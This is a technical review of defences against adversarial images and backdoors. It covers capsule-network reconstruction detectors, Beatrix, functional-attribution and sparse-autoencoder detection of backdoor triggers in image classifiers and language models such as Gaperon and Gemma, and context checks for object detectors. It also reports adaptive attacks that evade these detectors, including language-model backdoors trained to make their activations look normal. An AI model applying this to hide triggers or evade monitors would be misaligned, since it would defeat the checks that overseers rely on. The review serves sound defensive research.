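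Five people labelled each house number. Counting only unanimous answers, they gave the target label to 69.7% of the undetected images from black-box attacks on the capsule network, compared with 14.3% of the images from successful black-box attacks on an ordinary network. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels.

This favours the defence because an adversarial image is supposed to make the network give a label that a person would not. If an attack has redrawn a 5 as a 0, "0" is a reasonable label, and the tables above overstate the number of real mistakes. The attacker also loses the advantage of making a change that people can't see.

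It counts only partly, however, because the house still has the number 5, so a system that acts on the altered picture still does what the attacker wants. White-box attacks also produced convincing target digits less often than black-box ones. On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the altered images were harder to identify than the originals but didn't reliably resemble the target class.

### How much do the parts contribute?

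DARCCC measures only the difference between the input image and the rebuilt one, not whether the parts agree, so it treats a missing part, a misplaced part and random noise alike. A face with its mouth upside down can produce conflicting votes, as in the third row of the toy example, but DARCCC doesn't check them. The votes could be checked directly. Zhao and colleagues scale each vote to length 1 and multiply the votes in pairs, which would give 1, 0 and −1 for the three rows of the example, apart from a constant factor. They use this measure to classify images with less computation, not to detect attacks.

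Reconstruction also works without capsules, since the ordinary networks too let no PGD attacks through on handwritten digits. Restricting the decoder to the predicted class helped both kinds of network against reconstructive PGD attacks with a chosen target. Capsules helped in most comparisons, but the voting may not be the reason. The networks in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* used a single routing pass, in which all the weights are still equal. Matching votes still add up to a longer vector, but the network never gives them more weight.

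Tests of the components support this doubt. Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021), in *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, trained networks on upright digits and tested them on shifted, rotated and stretched ones. A simplified capsule network classified 93.6% correctly without routing and 90.1% with it. A plain convolutional network that averaged its last feature maps reached 94.1%, compared with 79% for the original capsule network. Rebuilding the image from the predicted class helped both capsule and ordinary networks form more compact representations of properties such as rotation. The study didn't cover adversarial attacks, so it doesn't establish why capsules did better at detecting them.

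Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for the hierarchy of parts and wholes in 121 capsule architectures and didn't find it. In one architecture with several routing layers, each capsule in the middle layers had at most 16 active wholes to choose from, but its choice varied between fewer than two on average across the dataset, so the connections were almost the same for every image. Connections in the last layer varied more, and DARCCC's network has only that kind of layer, so the result applies to it less directly. A doctoral thesis, *Explainability and Robustness of Deep Visual Classification Models* (2023), cites evidence that the routing methods proposed up to then did worse than uniform or random routing.

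### Later attacks and larger images

Researchers disagreed early on about whether capsules make a classifier harder to fool. *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Michels, Uelwer and colleagues, 2019) found capsule networks as easy to fool as convolutional networks. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2021) then introduced an attack that targets the capsules' votes directly. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the capsule network's accuracy under PGD from 17.3% to 4.8%, close to the 0% of an ordinary network. When the attack also took the reconstruction detector into account, the share of images that fooled the network and escaped detection rose from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST, from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST, and from 94.7% to 96.8% on SVHN. Some of the robustness in earlier tests therefore came from attacks that were too weak.

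*An Evasion Attack against Stacked Capsule Autoencoder* (2020) showed that a later design, the stacked capsule autoencoder, was also vulnerable. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) still lists inherent robustness to adversarial attacks among the advantages of capsules, though it notes that earlier capsule networks struggled with complex images that have backgrounds and textures.

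The most complex dataset on which Qin and colleagues tested the detector was CIFAR-10, which has images of 32 × 32 pixels. They reported in 2020 that, with the three checks and a false positive rate of 5%, 28.9% of white-box attacks designed for the detector succeeded and escaped detection. Two earlier detectors without capsules missed about 98% of attacks designed for them. But the 28.9% may also be low because the attack was too weak, since ordinary PGD had given only 49.3% of images the chosen label in this network and the vote attack came later.

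Rebuilding larger images to detect attacks is difficult for two reasons. First, capsule networks classify them less accurately than other networks do. The best capsule network that Mitterreiter and colleagues cite reached 60.1% accuracy on ImageNet, when the best other networks reached about 91%. Second, the rebuilt image is hard to compare with the input, because two photographs of the same kind of object can differ in almost every pixel. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that it makes little sense to redraw a whole ImageNet scene from the capsule of one object. Their 2020 network added capsules for the background, which let the decoder draw more of the scene but also give it information that doesn't depend on the predicted class.

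Other designs reconstruct the image without capsules. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (2021) starts from the first few pixels of the input and generates the rest one by one, guided by the predicted label. A wrong label should conflict with those pixels and produce a poor copy. Checks based on scene context can rebuild a profile of an object's surroundings instead of pixels. But changing how the image is rebuilt doesn't remove the weakness that the reconstructive attack exploited. Some detectors of AI-generated images also rely on reconstruction error, and *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that attackers can fool them too.

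## Do backdoor triggers leave an abnormal combination of activations?

Most backdoor triggers that researchers have tested leave abnormal activations, even when every image carries a different trigger. A detector that multiplies the activations of pairs of filters caught about 90% or more of triggered images in most tests. Detection is much less certain when the trigger is something a normal image could contain, such as a smile, or when the attacker trains the network to hide the abnormal activations.

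### Two routes to one label

Suppose an attacker stamps a checkerboard on some training pictures and labels them all "airplane". The network learns to recognise airplanes by their wings and fuselage, but it also learns that a checkerboard means "airplane". When it is given a dog picture with the checkerboard, it outputs "airplane" even though the activations for wings are low and those for fur and legs may be high.

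Many defences rely on this mismatch. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) defines the latent separability assumption behind them. Under this assumption, clean and poisoned inputs with the attacker's label form separate clusters inside a backdoored network, while the inputs of any other class form a single cluster. The separation probably arises because the network learns a shortcut based only on the trigger and ignores the object's own features. However, an attacker can design the poisoned training data to suppress it.

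Backdoor triggers can be visible patches, faint patterns blended over the whole picture, slight warping, or natural attributes such as glasses (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). Many older defences work against a patch that the attacker reuses on every image but are less effective when each image has its own trigger.

### Multiplying pairs of channels

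In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) designed a detector, Beatrix, for this harder case, which they call a dynamic backdoor. A generator network makes a different trigger for each picture, and a trigger made for one picture rarely works on another. Clean and triggered activations then overlap so much that comparing their averages no longer separates them. Beatrix therefore compares products of activations.

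Take a layer with n channels, each the feature map of one filter, and write their activations as a table **v** with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

G = **vv**ᵀ, so that G_ij = Σ_u v_i(u) v_j(u).

G_ij is high when channels i and j are strongly active at the same positions u. Each diagonal entry G_ii describes channel i alone.

Beatrix repeats the calculation with the activations raised to a power p:

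G_ij^(p) = [Σ_u v_i(u)^p v_j(u)^p]^(1/p)

Higher powers give more weight to the strongest activations. Ma and colleagues found that powers above four hardly changed the false positive rate. For a layer with 512 channels, each power gives 131,328 different entries, or 525,312 for all four powers.

The defender has only about 30 clean images per class, far too few to estimate how half a million numbers vary together. Beatrix therefore treats each entry separately. It finds the median over the clean images of a class and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from that median. The normal range runs from 10 MADs below the median to 10 above it, or nearly seven standard deviations each way if the values follow a bell curve. An entry s then has the deviation

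- 0 if s lies within the range;
- (min − s)/min if s lies below it;
- (s − max)/max if s lies above it.

The image's score is the average deviation over all entries. Beatrix flags the image if its score exceeds a threshold, such as the 95th percentile for clean images. Like SAID, it compares the image with the class the network predicted, for example a dog labelled "airplane" with real airplanes.

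### Two normal channels, one abnormal pair

Suppose one channel responds to wings, another responds to engines, and each has only two positions. In clean airplane pictures, both channels respond most strongly at the same position.

| Image | Wing channel | Engine channel | Wing × wing | Engine × engine | Wing × engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplane | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
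| Triggered image | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Each channel has the same average and maximum in both images, so checking either channel alone reveals no difference. The product of the two falls from 10 to 6 because their strongest responses no longer coincide. If the median is 10 and the MAD is 0.2, the normal range is 8 to 12, and the deviation is (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25.

Squaring the activations makes the difference clearer. The entry for the pair falls from √(81 + 1) = 9.06 to √(9 + 9) = 4.24. With the same MAD, the deviation is 0.40. The average deviation over the six entries for both powers is 0.11 for the triggered image and 0 for the clean one.

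Beatrix tests whether features coincide but not where they lie in the image, because it sums over all positions. In the example, moving the wing and engine responses together to another corner would not change the result.

The other gap comes from giving each entry its own range. Suppose that in clean images the two channels are either both weak, with a product of 1 × 1 = 1, or both strong, with a product of 3 × 3 = 9. One strong and one weak channel give 3 × 1 = 3, which falls between 1 and 9 and can pass as normal even though that combination never occurs in clean images.

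### Detection rates and false alarms

Ma and colleagues used four sets of images: small photographs from CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, faces of 100 people, and 100 classes from ImageNet. The dynamic backdoors worked on at least 98.5% of triggered images in each set. The table shows results for detectors that judged images one at a time, with triggers in half of the test images. The false positive rates were calculated from the published precision. STRIP, an older detector, blends other pictures into the input and flags the input if the predicted label stays the same.

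| Trigger and images | Caught by Beatrix | Clean images flagged by Beatrix | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, traffic signs | 99.8% | 0.2% | 23.0% |
| Dynamic, CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 4.8% | 20.9% |
| Fixed, traffic signs | 99.8% | 3.7% | 86.7% |
| Fixed, CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 2.9% | 87.8% |
| Invisible and different for each image, ImageNet | 98.5% | 1.0% | 17.5% |

If only one image in a thousand carried a dynamic trigger, about a third of the alarms on traffic signs would be correct, compared with 2% on CIFAR-10.

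In the test closest to a broken part configuration, the attacker trained the network to answer "bird" when a picture combined an airplane and a car, so the trigger contained only familiar objects. At a false positive rate of 5%, Beatrix caught 92.1% of these pictures. It caught 89.9% of images whose trigger was a slight warp. Beatrix did worse outside vision, catching 75% to 90% of triggers in text and 77.5% in speech at the same false positive rate.

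Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls training and teaches the network to give triggered images normal-looking products of activations. On CIFAR-10, a moderate version of this attack worked on 94.6% of triggered images and left accuracy on clean images at 89.8%. Beatrix caught 83.3% of the triggered images at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 51.7% at 1%. A stronger version of the attack reduced these detection rates to 40.5% and 14.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images to 69.5%, which a buyer who tested the network would probably notice.

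### The same output for a different reason

Unusual activations are only indirect evidence that a network reached its label in an unusual way. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced in 2022, aims to determine directly whether an output arose through the usual internal process.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. Normally, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If a thief is about to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason. An anomaly detector should distinguish the two cases even though the outputs are identical. This differs from detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a network can process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

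ARC proposed backdoors as a clean test because researchers who plant a trigger know which process produced each output. It expected that recognising a triggered input would be far easier than discovering a backdoor without ever seeing the trigger. But ARC acknowledged that it had no adequate definition of an explanation for a network's behaviour, so practical detectors have to use substitutes for one.

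*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston et al., 2025) tested detectors based on such substitutes, using many kinds of features and scoring methods, on models trained to follow different rules in different contexts. Some detectors separated the contexts well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks.

### Changing the weights and watching the losses

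*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures whether two inputs depend on the same parts of a network by changing its weights slightly and observing which outputs are affected together, rather than by examining activations. For example, two airplane pictures both rely on the network's wing detector, so weakening it should make the network less confident about both. A picture of a dog with a checkerboard relies on something else, so its label should respond differently.

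The method needs the network's weights and a set of trusted images that the network processes normally. It has four steps:

- Record the label the network gives to each trusted and test image.
- Take about 2,000 small random steps through the weights, staying close to the original weights and to good performance on separate clean images.
- After each step, compute every image's loss, which is −ln of the probability the network now gives to the recorded label.
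- Correlate the test image's series of losses with that of each trusted image.

For image classifiers, one version of the score is

S(x) = max_c mean_{z in c} corr(ℓ_x, ℓ_z),

where ℓ_x and ℓ_z are the two series of losses and c is a class of trusted images. A clean image should correlate strongly with at least one class, so a low score is suspicious.

Suppose that a trusted airplane image has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 after four successive steps. A clean test image with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted image. A triggered image with losses of 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 has a correlation of 0 with it, although the network labels all three images "airplane".

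Keenan and colleagues explain the difference through the gradients **g** and **g**′ of two images' losses, which show how each loss responds to changes in the weights. The covariance of the losses is roughly

**g**ᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹**g**′,

where H measures how sharply the loss on trusted images curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ are settings. A hidden backdoor must mostly use directions in which the weights can change without harming normal predictions. If normal predictions depend only on the other directions, the covariance is zero.

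The separation is incomplete in practice. In a small network for handwritten digits, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, and 1,605 did so for triggered images. According to the theory, detection works only if a certain quantity exceeds 1, and it was only 1.15.

### Backdoors in images and text

The image tests used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored networks, with 25 combinations of attack and dataset. A defence's rating is

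(fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1)/2,

so a defence with no effect scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success from 100% to 4% and costs 10 points of clean accuracy scores 0.93.

When 5% of the training images were poisoned, the best version that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best competitor. Another version, which analyses all test images together, reached 0.97. It benefits from many triggered images relying on the same mechanism. These scores are optimistic because Keenan and colleagues chose each detector's best threshold after seeing the results, which a defender who has never seen a trigger can't do.

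With only 0.1% of the training images poisoned, the best one-at-a-time version averaged 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Weaker backdoors may explain part of this drop, because even a perfect defence scores 0.6 if an attack succeeds 20% of the time.

The advantage was larger in language models trained to give a hostile reply when a prompt contained a trigger. The table gives AUROCs for the small model Gemma 2-2B. The best competing detector in all three rows was TED, which uses activations.

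| Trigger | Functional attribution | Best activation-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker, after the most training | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| A fixed marker, with activations trained to look normal | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The training in the last row made the activations look normal to a detector based on activations. Nobody tried to make the losses of triggered and trusted inputs rise and fall together, so the row does not show that functional attribution resists an attacker who knows about it.

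The method also depends on the trusted images being clean. When 5% of them carried the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-based score on one CIFAR-10 backdoor fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect.

### Adversarial inputs and distribution shift

If functional attribution measures the internal process in general, it should also detect other anomalies. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the version that analyses all test images together had an AUROC of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for a query-based attack and 0.880 for FGSM. These figures don't show how well it would detect a single attacked image that arrives among normal ones.

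For distribution shift, Keenan and colleagues changed the measurement to track the probabilities of all labels, because an unfamiliar image often has no clear label. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those of the best of six established methods.

| Familiar data and unfamiliar images | One at a time | All together | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar images | 86.5% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
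| CIFAR-10, very different images | 90.4% | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-100, similar images | 79.7% | 76.9% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-100, very different images | 81.1% | 86.2% | 82.4% |

The method was therefore better at detecting backdoors than unfamiliar images. This may be because a network processes an unfamiliar animal with the same fur and leg detectors it uses for familiar ones, whereas a trigger determines the label through a separate mechanism.

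Functional attribution is also slow. It took about 0.12 seconds per small image and 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds per prompt. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation-based monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This saves time, but any trigger the first monitor misses will go undetected.

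### A smile as the trigger

A backdoor trigger that is a natural facial expression leaves little of the evidence that a check on parts could use. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) trained a face recognition network to identify anyone with a particular expression as one chosen person. The eyes, nose and mouth of a smiling face are real and in their normal places, and border officers can't ask travellers to remove a smile as they can with glasses.

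The table shows how often each expression worked in the more heavily poisoned networks and how many triggered images two detectors caught. Activation clustering sorts the activations just before the network's final layer into groups and looks for a separate group of poisoned images.

| Expression | Attack success | Caught by activation clustering | Caught by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 90% | 0% | 0% |
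| Arched eyebrows | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Narrowed eyes | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Slightly open mouth | 80% | 60% | 30% |

The test used only ten triggered images per expression, so one image accounts for 10 percentage points. The attack also needed heavy poisoning, at a rate Sarkar and colleagues give as 50%. At 33%, the open-mouth trigger worked on only three of the ten images. A defender who could inspect the training data would have a good chance of noticing so many images labeled with the wrong name.

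Once the network is in use, the remaining inconsistency is that the face doesn't belong to the person the network predicts. Activations for "eye" or "mouth" can't reveal this, because everyone has eyes and a mouth. A check would need activations that distinguish one person's features from another's. Beatrix might find the mismatch, since it compares an input with clean pictures of the predicted person, but its tests did not include facial expressions.

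### Latin words that change the language

A language model's features can show whether a backdoor trigger is present. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models with deliberately harmless backdoors. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and three others make it continue in German.

The team trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and looked for features that were active on the last piece of the trigger but not on control text. The controls included ordinary translation requests, because a feature that only represents French would otherwise look like a trigger detector. In a middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features had F1 scores of about 0.95 when triggered text made up 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data, and 1.00 when it made up 1%.

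A defender usually doesn't know the trigger. When the autoencoders had seen no triggered text, the best F1 in the same layer was still 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but in a later layer it was only 0.17 for French. Even then, Antoun and colleagues used triggered prompts to choose the best features. A defender without such prompts would have to find the right feature among tens of thousands.

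Some features in the attention layers detected the French trigger perfectly, but removing them did not stop the model from switching to French. Removing features from the residual stream, the vector that each layer updates in turn, however, reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. A detector can therefore use features that don't control the output, even though removing them won't repair the model.

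The choice of layer also matters for detection. In the final layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers. Activations in that layer mostly reflected that the model was going to write French, whatever the reason. Earlier studies of Gaperon found that the triggers redirect the model's ordinary language machinery instead of creating a separate mechanism. A detector that looks for an unusual process may therefore have to read earlier layers, before the trigger's signal merges with normal language processing.

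In the larger model, 13 of the 27 layers that could be compared had features that strongly detected both the French and German triggers. The 1-billion-parameter model had no such shared features. A feature found with a known trigger might therefore help detect an unknown one in a larger model, but Antoun and colleagues did not test this on any triggers beyond those used to select the features.

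## Can objects that do not belong together reveal an attack?

Objects can be treated as the parts of a scene. A stop sign usually stands near a stop line, a crossing or a street name, so a network that reports a speed-limit sign there may be wrong. Checks based on this idea caught most attacks that weren't designed to evade them. But when attackers also tried to pass the best-known check, the share of attacks that fooled the object detector without raising an alarm rose from about 19% to about 80%.

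### A stop sign read as a speed limit

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Connecting the Dots*, built that check, SCEME, for Faster R-CNN, an object detector with two stages. The first stage proposes regions of the image that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region. SCEME links every region to every other region and to an extra node for the whole scene, and lets them exchange messages. The messages can carry four kinds of context:

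- regions that cover the same object should get the same label;
- certain objects tend to appear together, in typical relative positions and sizes;
- objects suit some backgrounds better than others;
- an object should suit the scene as a whole.

Each region starts with a feature vector **r**, the activations that the detector uses to classify it. SCEME weights the other regions by their relevance and adds up their features to form a message. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that merges old information with new, then updates the region. In its usual form the update is

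**r**′ = **γ**_u **r** + (1 − **γ**_u) **c**,

where **c** is a candidate computed from the message and the old features. The update gate **γ**_u sets how much of each old feature survives, and a reset gate **γ**_r sets how much of the old features enters the candidate. Gate values lie between 0 and 1. If a feature is 0.8 and its candidate is 0.2, an update gate of 0.9 gives 0.74, while a gate of 0.3 gives 0.38.

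The gate values depend on how a region relates to its surroundings, so SCEME keeps them as a record of context. One unit handles messages from other regions and another handles the message from the whole scene, which makes four gate vectors. Together with the features, they form the region's context profile:

**x** = [**r**, **γ**_u1, **γ**_u2, **γ**_r1, **γ**_r2]

SCEME then trains one autoencoder for each object class and one for the background. Each autoencoder compresses a profile through a narrow layer and reconstructs it, so it learns to reproduce only profiles typical of its class. For a new region, SCEME uses the autoencoder for the detector's label and flags the region if the reconstruction error is above a threshold. DARCCC works similarly but reconstructs pixels.

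Suppose stickers on a stop sign make the detector classify it as a speed-limit sign. The zebra crossing and the street name still send messages to the sign's region and affect its gates. SCEME passes the resulting profile to the autoencoder for speed-limit signs, which reconstructs it poorly because such gate values were rare in its training data.

A profile with only two numbers shows the effect. Suppose the first number describes the sign's appearance and the second is a gate that opens near crossings. For normal speed-limit signs, the gate is about a tenth of the appearance value, and the autoencoder can output only points where it is exactly a tenth. The autoencoder reconstructs a normal sign at (0.9, 0.1) with an error of 0.01. It reconstructs the misread stop sign at (1.0, 0.9) as (1.08, 0.11), with an error of 0.80.

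### How much the surroundings add

Li and colleagues tested SCEME on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 kinds of object. COCO images contain 7.7 objects on average and VOC images 2.3. Each attack altered one object or one piece of background to make the detector miscategorize an object, miss it, or report one that wasn't there. The attacker knew the detector's parameters but did not try to evade the autoencoders. The stickers were digital, which gave the attacker more control than printed ones would. The table gives AUROCs for single regions in COCO images.

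| Attack | Feature squeezing | SCEME without gate values | SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, wrong category | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| Perturbation, hidden object | 0.682 | 0.976 | 0.984 |
| Perturbation, false object | 0.578 | 0.810 | 0.886 |
| Stickers, wrong category | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Stickers, hidden object | 0.687 | 0.954 | 0.968 |
| Stickers, false object | 0.540 | 0.971 | 0.989 |

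SCEME's AUROC was above 0.95 in nine of the twelve tests on the two datasets. The lowest, 0.869, was for false objects that a perturbation created in VOC images.

The middle column suggests that much of this success doesn't depend on the gates. Receptive fields in deep layers extend far beyond a region, so the region's features already include some context, and the comparison doesn't cleanly separate an object's appearance from its surroundings. But a simpler check that used only a graph of which objects appear together had AUROCs of just 0.605 and 0.546 for wrong categories on COCO. SCEME may therefore detect many attacks because the attacked region has abnormal activations rather than because the object is out of place.

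The gates matter more when false alarms must be rare. Li and colleagues attacked 1,000 stop signs from COCO and measured how many of the attacks each method detected.

| False positive rate per region | Feature squeezing | SCEME without gate values | SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 33% | 54% |
| 1% | 0% | 64% | 74% |
| 10% | 8% | 91% | 93% |

COCO has no category for speed-limit signs, so this test doesn't include the mistake that motivated SCEME, confusing a stop sign with a speed-limit sign. Both signs belong at the roadside, so telling them apart by context is probably harder than noticing a toaster there.

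The false positive rates are also lower than an operator would see, because they are measured per region rather than per image. If an image had 300 regions and false alarms were independent, a rate of 0.1% per region would flag 26% of normal images. False alarms probably cluster on the same objects, which would make the real figure lower.

A detector can also flag the wrong object. In one image, an attack changed the label of a horse, and SCEME flagged the unaltered person nearby, whose context no longer made sense. Li and colleagues report that this rarely happened.

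### Objects as words in a sentence

SCEME uses the internal features of Faster R-CNN, so it needs retraining when that network changes, and it doesn't work with one-stage detectors such as YOLO. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a check that needs only the detector's output. The check treats each detected object as a word and the whole scene as a sentence.

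A word consists of the object's category and the cell of a 3 × 3 grid that contains its centre. With COCO's 80 categories, this gives 80 × 9 = 720 possible words. A language model learns from labelled images to guess a hidden word from the other words in its sentence. To check a new image, it hides each object in turn and records how much confidence it gives to the word that the detector reported. The lowest value is the image's score:

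c = min_i f(w_i | all other words),

where w_i is the word for object i and f is the model's confidence in it.

Suppose an image shows a bus and a traffic light. From the traffic light alone, the model predicts "bus" with a confidence of 0.3, and from the bus alone it predicts "traffic light" with a confidence of 0.4. The score is the lower of the two, 0.3. An attack then changes the label "traffic light" to "toothbrush". The confidence falls to 0.002 for "bus" and is only 0.001 for "toothbrush", so the score is 0.001, and a threshold of 0.01 would flag the image. But because both confidences are low, they don't reliably show which label is wrong.

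The table gives AUROCs for whole images. For SCEME, Yin and colleagues used the highest reconstruction error of any region as the image's score.

| Check, images and detector | Wrong category | Hidden object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Language model, VOC, YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Language model, COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
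| Language model, COCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| SCEME, VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The language model's AUROC was above 0.72 in ten of twelve tests. The two exceptions were tests on hidden objects in COCO images, where it did little better than chance. A scene with eight objects usually still makes sense with seven, so the remaining words don't show that one is missing. SCEME did much better on hidden objects in VOC images, probably because it still examines the region where the object was. The language model also can't check an image with a single object, and Yin and colleagues left such images out.

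The check uses some spatial information as well as co-occurrence, and this helped even though the grid is coarse. Without the grid cells, its AUROC on VOC images with Faster R-CNN fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for wrong categories, from 0.74 to 0.63 for hidden objects, and from 0.88 to 0.84 for false objects.

It also caught some attacks that SCEME missed, such as a peacock misclassified as a boat and a horse as a dining table. Yin and colleagues suspect that SCEME's autoencoders sometimes rely on an object's appearance and make little use of its context.

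The language model misses wrong labels that suit the scene, such as a bus labelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that these errors do less harm because a self-driving vehicle would avoid hitting either one. Their argument is reasonable for vehicles but not for signs, since a 30 km/h limit read as 80 km/h would also suit the scene and could cause an accident.

### The same pixels in two crops

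Another kind of context check does not require knowing which objects belong together. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studies networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. These networks use a pixel's surroundings to label it. In a normal image, a small change in the visible surroundings seldom changes the label, except near the edges of objects. An adversarial perturbation often loses its effect when the network receives only part of the image.

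The check cuts two overlapping crops at random positions and has the network segment them separately. It then compares the labels in the overlap. For each class, it divides the area where both segmentations assign that class by the area where at least one does, then averages over the classes. It repeats this for K pairs of crops and flags the image if the average agreement is too low.

Suppose the overlap has 100 pixels. Both crops label 55 of them road and 35 car, and on the other ten, one crop's label is road and the other's is car. The agreement is 55/65 = 0.85 for road and 35/45 = 0.78 for car, or 0.81 on average. If an attack leaves only 20 pixels that both crops label road and ten that both label car, with disagreement on the other 70, the average falls to 0.17.

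Xiao and colleagues attacked street scenes so that the network's segmentation took the shape of a cartoon cat or assigned one class to the whole image. Detection using five or more pairs of crops had an AUROC close to 1. A simpler check, which compared the segmentation before and after blurring the image, did about as well against these ordinary attacks.

When the attacker planned for the checks, the AUROC of the blurring check fell to zero in several settings, far worse than guessing. The random-crop check still had an AUROC close to 1, even though the attacker tried to mislead the network on as many random crops as the defender would use, up to 50. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to there being so many possible crops that the attacker can't know which ones the check will choose.

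Those attacks changed the labels of nearly the whole scene, which makes disagreement easy to find. An attack that removes one distant pedestrian would affect far fewer pixels, and the experiments don't show whether the check would detect it. The result also depends on how well the attacker accounted for the randomness, so a stronger attack might succeed.

### Attacks that fit the scene

SCEME has no such randomness. Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), a team that included SCEME's lead author, tested it in *ADC* against white-box attackers who tried to fool the detector and satisfy the context check at once. They set the threshold so that SCEME wrongly flagged 10% of normal images.

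For wrong categories on VOC, adding the second goal made the attack slightly less successful at fooling the detector, with a rate of 88.63% instead of 97.02%. But the share of those successful attacks that SCEME failed to flag rose from 19.92% to 90.51%. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that achieved both goals:

- 0.9702 × 0.1992 = 19% for the ordinary attack;
- 0.8863 × 0.9051 = 80% for the adaptive attack.

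The same calculation for the other goals shows a large increase every time.

| Images and goal | Ordinary attack, overall success | Adaptive attack, overall success |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, wrong category | 19% | 80% |
| VOC, hidden object | 30% | 86% |
| VOC, false object | 39% | 66% |
| COCO, wrong category | 11% | 73% |
| COCO, hidden object | 11% | 69% |
| COCO, false object | 15% | 57% |

Keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. On VOC, attackers who knew the design but had to train their own copy on different images succeeded in 81% of attempts to have an object assigned the wrong category.

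One remaining obstacle for attackers was a limit on where they could change the image. The adaptive attacks above altered the whole picture, including the surroundings. When the attacker could alter only the target object, the share of attacks on VOC that fooled the detector into choosing a wrong category fell to 66.74%. SCEME failed to flag 88.70% of those successes, so overall success dropped from 80% to 59%. For attacks that made the detector report false objects, overall success dropped from 66% to 33%. It dropped least for attacks that hid an object, from 86% to 79%, probably because a missing object seldom contradicts the rest of the scene. The restriction is realistic for someone who can put a sticker on a sign but can't alter the whole street.

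Attacks also tended to succeed less often in COCO images that contained more objects. Yin and colleagues suspect that this is because it is harder to make a false label fit many other objects at once. In one successful attack, the detector labelled a car as a television and also falsely detected a table in the car park, which made the television less surprising. Each additional false object is another error that a different kind of check could catch.

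Cai, Rane and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, found that attackers who cannot query a system can still often get past a check of whether the detected objects normally appear together. Their tests assumed that the attacker and the defender had the same co-occurrence data, which they acknowledge is rarely true in practice. The check also ignored the objects' sizes and positions, so the finding is weaker evidence about checks that use spatial structure.

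### Evidence from more than one moment

A vehicle sees a sign many times as it approaches, so a check can use more than a single image. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) turned a simulated vehicle's recent detections into a written description and asked a language model to look for inconsistencies. In one case, the detection changed from a stop sign 25 metres ahead to a 100 km/h speed-limit sign as the vehicle got closer.

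GPT-4 detected about 83% of the attacks, while the smaller models Llama 3 and Gemma detected 64% and 74%. About half of GPT-4's reasons concerned changes over time, a quarter concerned positions, and a quarter concerned context, so most of its reasons were not about an object that didn't belong. The design assumes that the vehicle has already recorded several frames without interference. If stickers make the detector misread a sign from its first appearance, no earlier label contradicts the false one.

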